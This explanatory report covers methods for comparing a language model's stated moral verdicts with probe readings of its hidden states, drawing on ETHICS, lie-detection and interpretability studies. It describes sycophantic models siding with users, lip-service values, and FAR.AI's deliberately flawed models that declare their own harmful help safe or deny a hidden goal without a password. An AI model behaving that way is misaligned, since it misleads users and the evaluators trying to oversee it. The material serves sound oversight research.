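# Checking what an AI says about right and wrong against what can be read inside it

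## What is being compared, and why compare it?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text, including answers to moral questions. To find out whether those answers match anything inside the model, researchers can compare the judgment in its output with a measurement of its internal activity while it processes the same question. Most of the tools come from research on lie detection, which aims to detect when a model states something that its internal activity marks as false. Few studies make the full comparison for ethics, and much of the evidence comes from work on either the output or the internal activity alone.

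Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, asked models to rate how wrong it is for a student to copy a classmate's answer sheet on a final exam, from 1 for "not at all wrong" to 5 for "extremely wrong". A researcher could also record the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the description, and feed them to a small classifier that has learned to separate wrong acts from acceptable ones. Nunes and colleagues collected only the ratings, so this second measurement is an illustration. If the model answers 4, a classifier result of 90 percent for "wrong" would agree with the rating, while a result of 10 percent would be a disagreement that needs explaining.

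### Language models, hidden states and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model, given some text, assigns a high probability to the token that came next. To write an answer, the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The model puts the incoming text through many layers of calculation, often several dozen, before it makes a prediction. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, for each token. This list is called the hidden state. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but the hidden state at the end of the exam sentence depends on all the words before it, so it can carry information about the act as a whole.

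A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from hidden states. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability,

p(wrong) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to examples with known labels. The method rests on what *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes as the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If a model encodes wrongness in some other way, a linear probe can miss it.

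This report calls the judgment in the model's output the "verbal verdict" and the probe's score for the same question the "internal reading". The term "internal reading" is meant to be neutral, because a high score might reflect the model's own evaluation, if it has one, or only something correlated with it, such as information about what most people would answer.

### Four possible outcomes

With two possible verdicts and two possible readings, there are four combinations.

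| Verbal verdict | Internal reading | What this suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The model condemns the act sincerely |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | The model approves of the act sincerely |
| Wrong | Acceptable | The condemnation is lip service: the model voices a value it does not hold |
| Acceptable | Wrong | The model withholds its disapproval, perhaps to please the user or to follow an instruction |

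Lip service is mainly a problem for a developer, who may pass a model that should have failed a test of its values before release. Withheld disapproval is a problem for the user who asks for advice about the exam and gets reassurance.

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) presents a measure of a mismatch much like withheld disapproval, but on factual questions. The researchers trained a probe to separate true claims from false ones under neutral questioning. Then a simulated user confidently asserted a wrong answer, and the researchers looked for cases where the probe had marked the truth but the model's final line sided with the user. Changing an answer to agree with or please the user is called sycophancy. Sycophantic answers tended to have a high truth score under neutral questioning and a low one during the model's explanation. The measure separated sycophantic answers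 from honest ones only modestly. It ranked a random sycophantic answer above a random honest one 55 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shiromani and colleagues also warn that "internal belief" is only their shorthand for agreement with a direction that the probe has learned. A moral version would replace "is this claim true?" with "is this act wrong?", and the warning would apply at least as strongly.

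Models do not always give a definite answer that can be compared with a probe's reading. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one other life. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed models on 687 clear cases ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") and 680 ambiguous ones ("Should I tell a white lie?"). Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. The comparison is therefore easiest to run on acts that almost everyone judges alike, but those are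 also the acts for which a model has had the most practice at producing the expected answer.

Each entry in the right-hand column of the table is a first guess and may be wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on probes that disagree with a model's factual answers, concludes that the model is probably not lying in such cases, and that the probe and the output use different routes to a prediction.

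### What counts as a lie, and what counts as sincere

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programs, define a lie as a false statement that the model knows is false. They can check whether the statement is false against the facts. To establish that the model knows this, they ask the question in a neutral setting, record the answer, then ask again under pressure and look for a contradiction. When they had another model review the resulting labels, about a quarter changed, which gives some idea of how hard it is to tell deception from confusion.

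Requiring a lie to be actually false causes trouble in ethics, because philosophers dispute whether a sentence like "copying in an exam is wrong" can be true or false at all. Those who think it can still disagree about which moral sentences are true. A more workable definition drops this requirement and counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false. If a model believes that copying is acceptable but outputs that it is wrong, it is lying, whether or not copying is actually wrong. Whether models have beliefs in the required sense remains open.

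Some technical papers use the word "lie" more loosely. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) counts probes that distinguish true statements from false ones as progress toward lie detectors. But such a probe can also respond to a false sentence that the user typed and the model never asserted.

Sincerity is the broader notion. A statement is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind it purports to express. An apology purports to express regret, so one made without regret is insincere even if it contains no false sentence. A moral verdict might purport to express a belief, a feeling of disapproval or a readiness to act, and the conditions for its sincerity depend on which of these it is.

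### Why moral talk is weak evidence

The way developers train a model gives a reason to look inside it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text of all kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from selected pairs of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that this kind of training rewards responses people rate highly, and that people do not always like what is true. The same reasoning applies to ethics. If raters approve of an answer that condemns cheating, training makes such answers more likely, and the reward depends only on the answer's text.

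The preference stage's share of the problem is less certain than researchers once assumed. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for excessive protection of the user's self-image, analyzed 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference datasets. The preferred responses were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that ties were common in such data and that the largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference alignment, and preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine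 comparisons. SmolLM3's score on the ELEPHANT benchmark rose from 41 percent after pre-training to 77 percent after fine-tuning, then fell to 74 percent after preference alignment.

These results change the explanation of where the pressure comes from, but the model's stated moral verdict is still unreliable as evidence. During supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the responses the model learns to imitate, and it can learn to give approved moral answers through imitation just as well as through reward.

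The effects show up in moral advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the 11 models in the ELEPHANT study affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. A model that tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault cannot be expressing one stable evaluation each time. The outputs reveal this inconsistency, but we cannot tell from them which verdict, if either, matches an evaluation inside the model.

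Polished moral reasoning does not help much either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. The models clustered in the top two stages, 5 and 6, while stage 4 is the most common among human adults. Some gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper's hypothesis is that models have picked up the style of advanced moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which it calls "moral ventriloquism".

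Many internal processes can produce the same good answer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several: a stable representation of the value in question, a rule of thumb that responds to signs of being tested, a shortcut to reward, and a strategy of deception. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a related distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). A model that only imitates moral reasoning can pass tests that measure only performance.

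Asking the model about itself brings back the same problem. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not inspect its internal state. It only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favored. This matters in practice because at least one developer, Anthropic, wants more than good answers. In the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic hopes for values that are "genuinely held" and expects values imposed from outside to be brittle. The constitution also says that Claude may be uncertain whether its reports about itself match what is happening inside it.

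Researchers have also compared models' outputs with each other. In 2024 Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since superseded, were roughly as consistent as people within a single questionnaire, but that the abstract principles they endorsed did not predict their verdicts on concrete cases. The researchers called this hypocrisy, although they had compared only what the models said, not what they did. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's judgments with its choices of action. OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five scenarios, but the researchers had selected those scenarios partly based on the model's own actions, so the figure is not a general rate. Tests like these can expose contradictions, but they cannot distinguish a model that holds its stated values from one that has learned to voice them consistently.

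### FAR.AI's proposal, and what ethics adds

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, makes the general case for reading a model's internal activity. The team mainly worries that a model will acquire bad goals, learn to deceive, deceive its evaluators, and then do harm once it is in use. A working lie detector could stop this during evaluation. The team defines a lie detection method as any method that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question, even if the model would not have produced that statement. For example, a researcher might fill in "yes" as the model's answer to a follow-up question about its honesty and check whether that answer registers as a lie. The team considers it an open question whether this variant is practical.

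The main alternative is to have a second, trusted model read the outputs. FAR.AI built several models with deliberate flaws to show how this can fail. One judged nearly all transcripts accurately but declared its own help with bioweapons safe. Another always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied having this goal unless the questioner supplied a password, so its denials gave the trusted model no evidence of the goal. A linear probe has no goals, so it cannot collude, and it can use information that never reaches the output.

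The team's central premise is that a model engaged in strategic deception probably needs some internal representation of the truth it is hiding to keep its false story consistent across many situations. The team acknowledges that a probe may pick out the wrong feature or fail on material unlike its training examples, and that a model might learn to hide information from it.

FAR.AI's proposal covers lies in general and does not treat moral statements separately. Extending it to ethics is attractive because the team's worry starts with a model that has bad goals, and reading how the model judges acts would give more direct evidence about those goals than reading whether it tells the truth about dates and places.

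The extension also makes the method harder to validate. In February 2026 FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers to agree on standards for this kind of work, and *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five requirements they considered essential. Two of these are to establish ground truth, meaning a way to know whether the model is lying, and to specify exactly what the method detects. Researchers can at least label factual statements true or false by checking them against the world, but the labels for moral statements usually come from human judgments. A probe trained on those labels may learn only to predict what people would say about the student in the exam. The model's verbal verdict may also be a prediction of what people would say, in which case the probe and the verdict would agree whatever the model valued.

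The premise that deception leaves a trace is also weaker in this setting. FAR.AI's team concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex to a question like "Are you misaligned?", without representing any truth that the answer hides. "Cheating is wrong" is a very well-rehearsed answer, so a model could give it without holding that view or hiding a contrary one, and a search for lies would find nothing.

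## How is the comparison made, step by step?

### The 2021 "moral direction"

The method grew out of work on BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words instead of holding a conversation. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, took 54 verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" and put each into ten question templates, for example "Should I lie?" For each verb they averaged the model's numerical representations of the questions into a single list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. "Kill" and "murder" lay at one end of this direction and "congratulate" and "smile" at the other, so the researchers called it the moral direction. The score of a new phrase is

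score = *u* · *m*,

where *u* is the phrase's representation and *m* is the moral direction.

These scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Principal component analysis needs no labels for right and wrong, but the researchers had picked verbs that an earlier method rated as positive, negative or neutral. When they picked verbs at random, the correlation was moderate at best.

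Schramowski and colleagues also listed the words BERT suggested next to the internal scores. For "Harming strangers is a ... behaviour", BERT's top suggestions included "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", while the phrase got the lowest possible score on the moral direction. We can learn little about sincerity from this apparent mismatch, because BERT was not trained to give approved answers and "normal" was just a likely word for the gap.

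Current models answer moral questions directly, so researchers can now compare a model's stated verdict with what they read inside it. Researchers also tend to train probes on labeled examples instead of looking for the direction of greatest variation, and they test the probes on examples held back from training.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) comes closest to a complete modern procedure, though it covers motives rather than verdicts. Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, read a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who discovers that another doctor has been charging an insurer for work that was never done. In some versions Bauer says nothing, and in others Bauer reports the fraud. The model rated how far Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. Wu and Shi also used probes to read the same four motives from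 its hidden states. Most of the steps would work for verdicts on acts too.

### Choosing the questions

Researchers often take moral questions from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has five parts:

- **Justice:** is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves?
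- **Deontology:** is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a reasonable duty for someone in this role?
- **Virtue:** does this character trait fit the person in the scenario?
- **Utilitarianism:** which of two situations is more pleasant?
- **Commonsense morality:** did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

The commonsense part suits the comparison best because its task is to judge an act. Many of its examples come in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target in the first example and at a person the same distance away in the second.

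Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out dilemmas. They had other workers relabel the examples and dropped those with low agreement. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India matched the commonsense labels 93.9 percent of the time, so agreement is not quite universal even on these clear cases. The dataset has been public since 2020, so current models may have been trained on its examples and labels.

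### Getting the verbal verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict is to ask for a one-word answer, but this throws information away. A researcher can instead read off the probabilities that the model gives to "wrong" and "acceptable" as its next token, and divide each by their sum. Wu and Shi used a scale from 1 to 6 and computed the expected rating,

*R* = 1 · *p*(1) + 2 · *p*(2) + ... + 6 · *p*(6),

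where *p*(*k*) is the probability of the digit *k* after this rescaling. Their rules excluded any rating for which the six digits together had less than a 20 percent probability, since the model was then mostly heading for some other kind of answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how badly a one-word answer can mislead. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

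Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was also in the model's output probabilities. The model's preference for "YES" over "NO" was stronger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and this margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89. But the margin was always above zero, so the model favored "YES" every time. When the researchers replaced the zero cutoff with a single value fitted on other problems, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

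A model that calls every act acceptable could have the same fault. A probe would disagree with it on all the wrong acts, which would look like withheld disapproval. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with the model's probabilities before calling anything a mismatch. Moving the cutoff is risky, though, because a model that shades all its verdicts toward approval would also have a constant offset, and the correction would erase it. Researchers can check for this by looking at the model before its later training. Villuri and colleagues found a similar offset in Qwen3-0.6B after pre-training alone, so training on approved answers had not created it.

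### Choosing a layer and a token

The researcher must also choose which hidden states to read. Wu and Shi read them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs its rating, so the rating and the internal reading come from the same run at the same position. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* averages the hidden states over all tokens of a sentence. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) follows models that reason in four written steps and reads the hidden states at the last token of each step.

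The choice of layer matters because the judgment forms gradually. According to *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a good-or-bad judgment reaches half its final size between 60 and 90 percent of the way through Llama and Qwen models, and later in Gemma models. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) compared probes at 65 percent depth, the point at which a probe for one part of ETHICS worked best on the other parts.

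The last layer is a poor place for the probe. The model's preference between two one-word answers is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final hidden state, so a probe there can nearly reproduce the verdict, and agreement between the two would mean very little.

A researcher with dozens of layers to choose from could pick the one that gives the most striking result. Wu and Shi guarded against this by fixing their choice before the main experiment. A layer qualified only if the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.8 on unseen events and an irrelevant sentence ("Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon") barely changed the probe's reading. For intent to harm, the reading for a sentence denying the motive also had to stay below the halfway point of the scale.

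### Fitting the probe

There are two common ways to find the probe's direction. One is to fit the logistic probe described earlier, p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), by choosing *w* and *b* to make the following sum over the training examples as small as possible:

−Σ [ *y* log p + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is 1 for acts labeled wrong and 0 for the others. The first part penalizes confident errors. The second part, whose strength λ the researcher sets, discourages large weights that fit quirks of the training examples.

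The alternative is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract:

*d* = μ(wrong) − μ(acceptable).

The score of a new act is *d* · *h*, and σ can turn it into a number between 0 and 1. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced probes of this kind for true and false statements and explained why logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the model's hidden states also vary with how violent a scene is, and the direction for violence partly overlaps with the one for wrongness. A logistic probe tilts away from violence to separate the training examples cleanly, so it classifies them well but no longer points along wrongness. The difference of means does not tilt if violence is equally common in both groups. In the paper's tests, difference-of-means probes generalized slightly better to new kinds of statements.

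Wu and Shi found a larger contrast when they changed the hidden states directly. The model's rating hardly moved when they pushed the states along the logistic probe's direction by up to five times the distance between the two groups, but it moved steadily when they pushed them along the difference of means. A direction can therefore sort examples well even though the model's answer barely depends on it.

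Whichever method they use, researchers must test the probe on items that were not used to train it, and they must keep related items in the same set. If the shooting at the paper target is in the training set and the shooting at the person is in the test set, the test is too easy. Wu and Shi kept all versions of an event on the same side of the split. Even this does not establish that the probe detects morality. When Xu and colleagues reworded their test scenarios, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original wording.

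A probe may also need replacing when the model changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted a new truth probe to each model they retrained, because training can rotate the direction the old probe used.

### The labels decide what a mismatch means

A probe learns whatever its labels reward, so the choice of labels largely determines how to interpret a disagreement.

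If a probe trained on labels that reflect human consensus, like those in ETHICS, classifies an item as "wrong" and the model answers "acceptable", the model may simply disagree with most people and say so openly. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judgments on 500 items from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.1 percent of the time. A probe that reproduced the human majority perfectly would therefore differ from each of these models on about one item in nine, even if the models answered sincerely.

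A researcher can train the probe on **the model's own neutral verdicts**, meaning its answers when asked about each act in plain terms. The probe is then applied in a setting that could bias the model's verdict, such as a conversation with a user who is proud of having cheated. A mismatch between the probe and the model's answer there means that the answer has moved away from what the model outputs under neutral questioning. This is a good way to look for sycophancy. But agreement under neutral questioning is partly built in, since the probe was trained on those answers. If they are insincere, the probe still learns to predict them.

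**True and false factual statements.** These labels don't depend on anyone's moral opinions. Marks and Tegmark used simple claims such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements of this type. The researcher then applies the probe to "Copying in an exam is wrong" and checks whether it classifies the statement as true. A mismatch with the model's answer would come closest to the ordinary idea of a lie, but only if a direction learned from geography and arithmetic also works for ethics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes carry over well among several kinds of truth, including ethical truth, but fail on sycophantic lies. For one model, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false claims about cities was nearly perpendicular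 to the one for the same claims with "not" added. Since moral questions often involve both "wrong" and "not wrong", the training set should contain statements with and without "not".

Wu and Shi avoided this choice because they studied motives. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, and every version stated why the person acted. A story can establish that a character acted out of spite by saying so, but saying that the character acted wrongly doesn't settle whether they did. Researchers have also looked for moral directions without using labels, which brings different problems.

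### The model's own answer or a supplied statement

The probe can read hidden states while the model produces its own answer or while it processes a statement someone else wrote. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls the setting on-policy if the model generated the statement and off-policy if a researcher specified it.

Only the model's own answer can be a lie in the ordinary sense. A reading taken on a sentence the user typed can show at most how the model evaluates that sentence. The case is less clear when the researcher writes the sentence into the model's side of the conversation, because the model then processes the words as if they were its own earlier reply, although it might never have chosen them.

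Supplied statements let the researcher present "this is wrong" and "this is acceptable" for the same act and compare the two readings. With the model's own answers, the probe may pick up clues from the text. When Villuri and colleagues let models write out their conclusions freely, a simple classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Wu and Shi avoided this problem by reading the hidden state just before the answer.

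The placement may not always matter much. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, then repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's turn and got similar results. But the statements were mostly factual claims, and a model trained to give approved moral answers may well treat "copying is fine" differently when it appears as its own reply.

### Putting both on one scale

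A rating of 4 out of 6 and a probe score of 2.3 are not directly comparable. Converting the score to a probability does not fix this, because probes can give wrong answers high probabilities on material unlike their training data. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on the commonsense part of ETHICS and applied it to the justice part. Its accuracy was 51 percent, about chance, yet its confidence stayed high.

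Wu and Shi's solution was to anchor both measurements to the same texts. For each motive they computed

index = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀),

where *s* is the score for the story about Dr Bauer, *s*₁ is the average score for texts that state the motive, and *s*₀ is the average for texts that state an opposite motive. They did this once with the probe's scores and once with the model's ratings, and then subtracted the internal index from the expressed one.

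When Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic, duty had an internal index of 0.69 and an expressed index of 1.18, and concern for others had 0.05 and 0.79. The model therefore rated Bauer as more virtuous than the probe readings of its hidden states indicated. The two indices were almost the same for self-interest (−0.11 and −0.15), and for intent to harm the difference was within the margin of error, so there was no higher internal reading behind the low ratings for bad motives. To check that the probe could detect malice, the researchers added a sentence stating that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, and the internal index rose to between 0.90 and 1.01.

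This kind of anchoring can find a gap that is specific to the story, but it can miss one that affects everything the model outputs. If the model inflates its ratings of the anchor texts in the same way as its ratings of the story, the rescaling cancels the inflation.

### Counting mismatches

For a simple yes-or-no comparison, the last step is to count the questions on which the verdict and the reading differ. The count means little without an estimate of how many mismatches the probe's errors would produce.

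Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher asks a model 1,000 moral questions, and the probe correctly identifies the model's own evaluation 90 percent of the time. Suppose first that every verdict is sincere. The probe will still be wrong on about 100 questions, and each error will appear as a mismatch. Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 verdicts are insincere:

| Invented example | Probe matches verdict | Mismatch |
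|---|---|---|
| 980 sincere verdicts | 882 | 98 |
| 20 insincere verdicts | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 884 | 116 |

The count rises only from about 100 to about 116. Chance alone would typically move it by 9 or 10 in either direction, so the researcher could easily miss the difference. Fewer than one in six of the mismatches would be real insincerity, and the researcher couldn't tell from the count which ones they are.

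An accuracy of 90 percent is realistic for this kind of probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, Xu and colleagues' probes reached 95 percent for the virtue part of ETHICS and 84 percent for the utilitarian part. But those figures measure how often the probes predicted human labels correctly. The comparison depends on how often they misread the model's own evaluations. Nobody has an independent record of those evaluations, so that error rate is unknown and could be higher.

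A researcher can account for the noise by comparing two conditions. Suppose the same 1,000 questions produce 100 mismatches under neutral questioning and 250 when the user defends the act (invented numbers again). A constant error rate cannot explain the increase. The researcher would still have to check that the user's remarks did not make the probe less accurate.

The comparison can also use average gaps instead of individual cases, as Wu and Shi did, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Their margin of error depends heavily on the probe's training data. When they refitted the probe on 10,000 random resamples of its 70 training events, the gap for duty, 0.49 on average, ranged from 0.28 to 0.70. When they resampled only the simulated survey respondents and kept the probe fixed, the margin of error shrank to 0.01 or 0.02, which would have made the result look far more precise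 than it was.

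## Does the probe read a moral evaluation or something that goes with it?

A probe that sorts wrong acts from acceptable ones may be responding to anything that differs between the two groups. Wrong acts also tend to be rude, reckless or upsetting to read about, and people use different words to describe them. We can't tell from high accuracy on a test set which of these the probe is responding to, since it could sort most test items correctly using any of them.

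### Cruelty, bad manners and a forgotten tent

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini asked whether models have machinery specific to moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by a single standard. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four annotators saw the intended difference.

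| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
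| None (description only) | 40 | the harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters completed sentences that began with each phrase and either "is morally" or just "is". The score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total probability of 14 disapproving ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produce the difference in score. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one, and even a small model has hundreds of them. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase but swapped in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the score moved. They then computed each head's share of the total effect,

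share(*h*) = |*e*(*h*)| / Σ |*e*(*h*′)|,

where *e*(*h*) is the change in score from swapping head *h* and the sum runs over all heads in the model.

In each model, the researchers picked ten heads that affected the answers on a separate set of moral pairs. These heads' share of the effect was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, though it should have been if they specialized in morality. Across all models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (uncertainty range 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it. When the researchers replaced the ten heads' output with its average, the typical model lost 23 percent of its preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28 percent on the other pairs.

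The same heads mattered for sentences that the researchers had not written. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, removing these heads took away 37 to 39 percent of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The heads also accounted for the same share of the difference on pairs like winning and losing a raffle, where nobody does anything right or wrong, as on judgments of conduct, at least when the prompt did not contain "morally".

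The most important result for probes is that the directions for moral and non-moral judgments are similar. Liga and colleagues used the difference of means to find the direction from unacceptable to acceptable phrases, once with the moral pairs and once with the pairs about other standards. The cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Adding the non-moral direction to the hidden states also raised the models' evaluation of moral phrases, in all 14 models. A probe trained on "wrong" and "acceptable" acts is therefore probably in large part a probe for "bad" and "good".

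A weaker control would have given the opposite impression. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral prompts than on descriptions of things like the weather. But nearly every head showed a larger effect, and the average difference almost vanished when the researchers compared moral prompts with other judgments in the same wording. This is a reason to be wary of reports of a "moral" component that compare moral text only with neutral text.

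### Can a general evaluation still serve?

Suppose the student copies the answer sheet, nobody notices, and the student passes. A probe for general approval might give a favorable reading because the copying worked, while the model's output condemns it as dishonest. The condemnation would then look like lip service even if it were sincere. The 227 pairs cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers dropped pairs in which a second standard mattered as much as the intended one. Before trusting a probe, a researcher could test it on wrong acts that are clever or profitable and on right acts that are rude or leave the person who does them worse off.

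A defender of the method can answer that the comparison only requires an internal state that normally drives the model's moral answers, even if that state also drives other judgments. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or apply a general one, but a person's condemnation of theft can be sincere even if the same capacity also handles bad manners. If a general evaluation normally leads the model to answer "wrong", but the model answers "acceptable" to a user who is proud of having cheated, the mismatch is still informative.

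We find this reply persuasive in principle, and the ETHICS result supports it, since the models relied on the shared heads for moral scenarios. But the evidence is incomplete. More than 60 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios remained after those heads were removed. The models were also completing raw text, not answering a user in a conversation. When they had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models.

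Even if the heads affect the model's verdict, a particular probe's direction may not. Wu and Shi's logistic probe sorted examples well, although the model's rating hardly depended on the probe's direction. A researcher who relies on the reply therefore has to show that changing the model's activity along the probe's own direction changes the verdict. The researcher should test this with neutral questions, because when a model answers insincerely, its evaluation no longer determines its answer, and a failure to change the answer would not count against the probe.

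It may also be possible to read the kind of evaluation separately from approval. After a few examples, the models could complete "... is a matter of" with the annotators' standard 81 to 92 percent of the time. Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and doing so without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90 percent of the time. This information contributed little to the judgment. In seven of the eight models tested, all with at most 3 billion parameters, interfering with its direction reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2 to 11 percent. Still, a researcher could use one probe for approval and another for the standard, and set aside cases where the standard is not mainly moral.

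Different kinds of evaluation can also distort one another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, took 17 actions ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. Human raters' moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Inside Qwen2.5-7B, readings along a moral direction and a grammatical direction correlated at up to 0.75. The model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

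The distortion was one-sided, which is encouraging for moral probes. Immoral content lowered the grammar readings and distorted the readings of what an object was worth, but neither grammatical errors nor the object's price noticeably affected the moral readings. Cho and colleagues also checked their moral direction against human ratings of 464 scenarios and found significant correlations. But a direction that passes this check may reflect what people would judge, even if the model has no evaluation of its own.

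### Words that give the answer away

Some researchers look for moral content with sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into a few active components, called features, from a large learned set. People or another model then label the features. Liga and colleagues collected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones and found that most of them responded to the word "morally". In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 91 such features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised the activation to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered it to 0.007.

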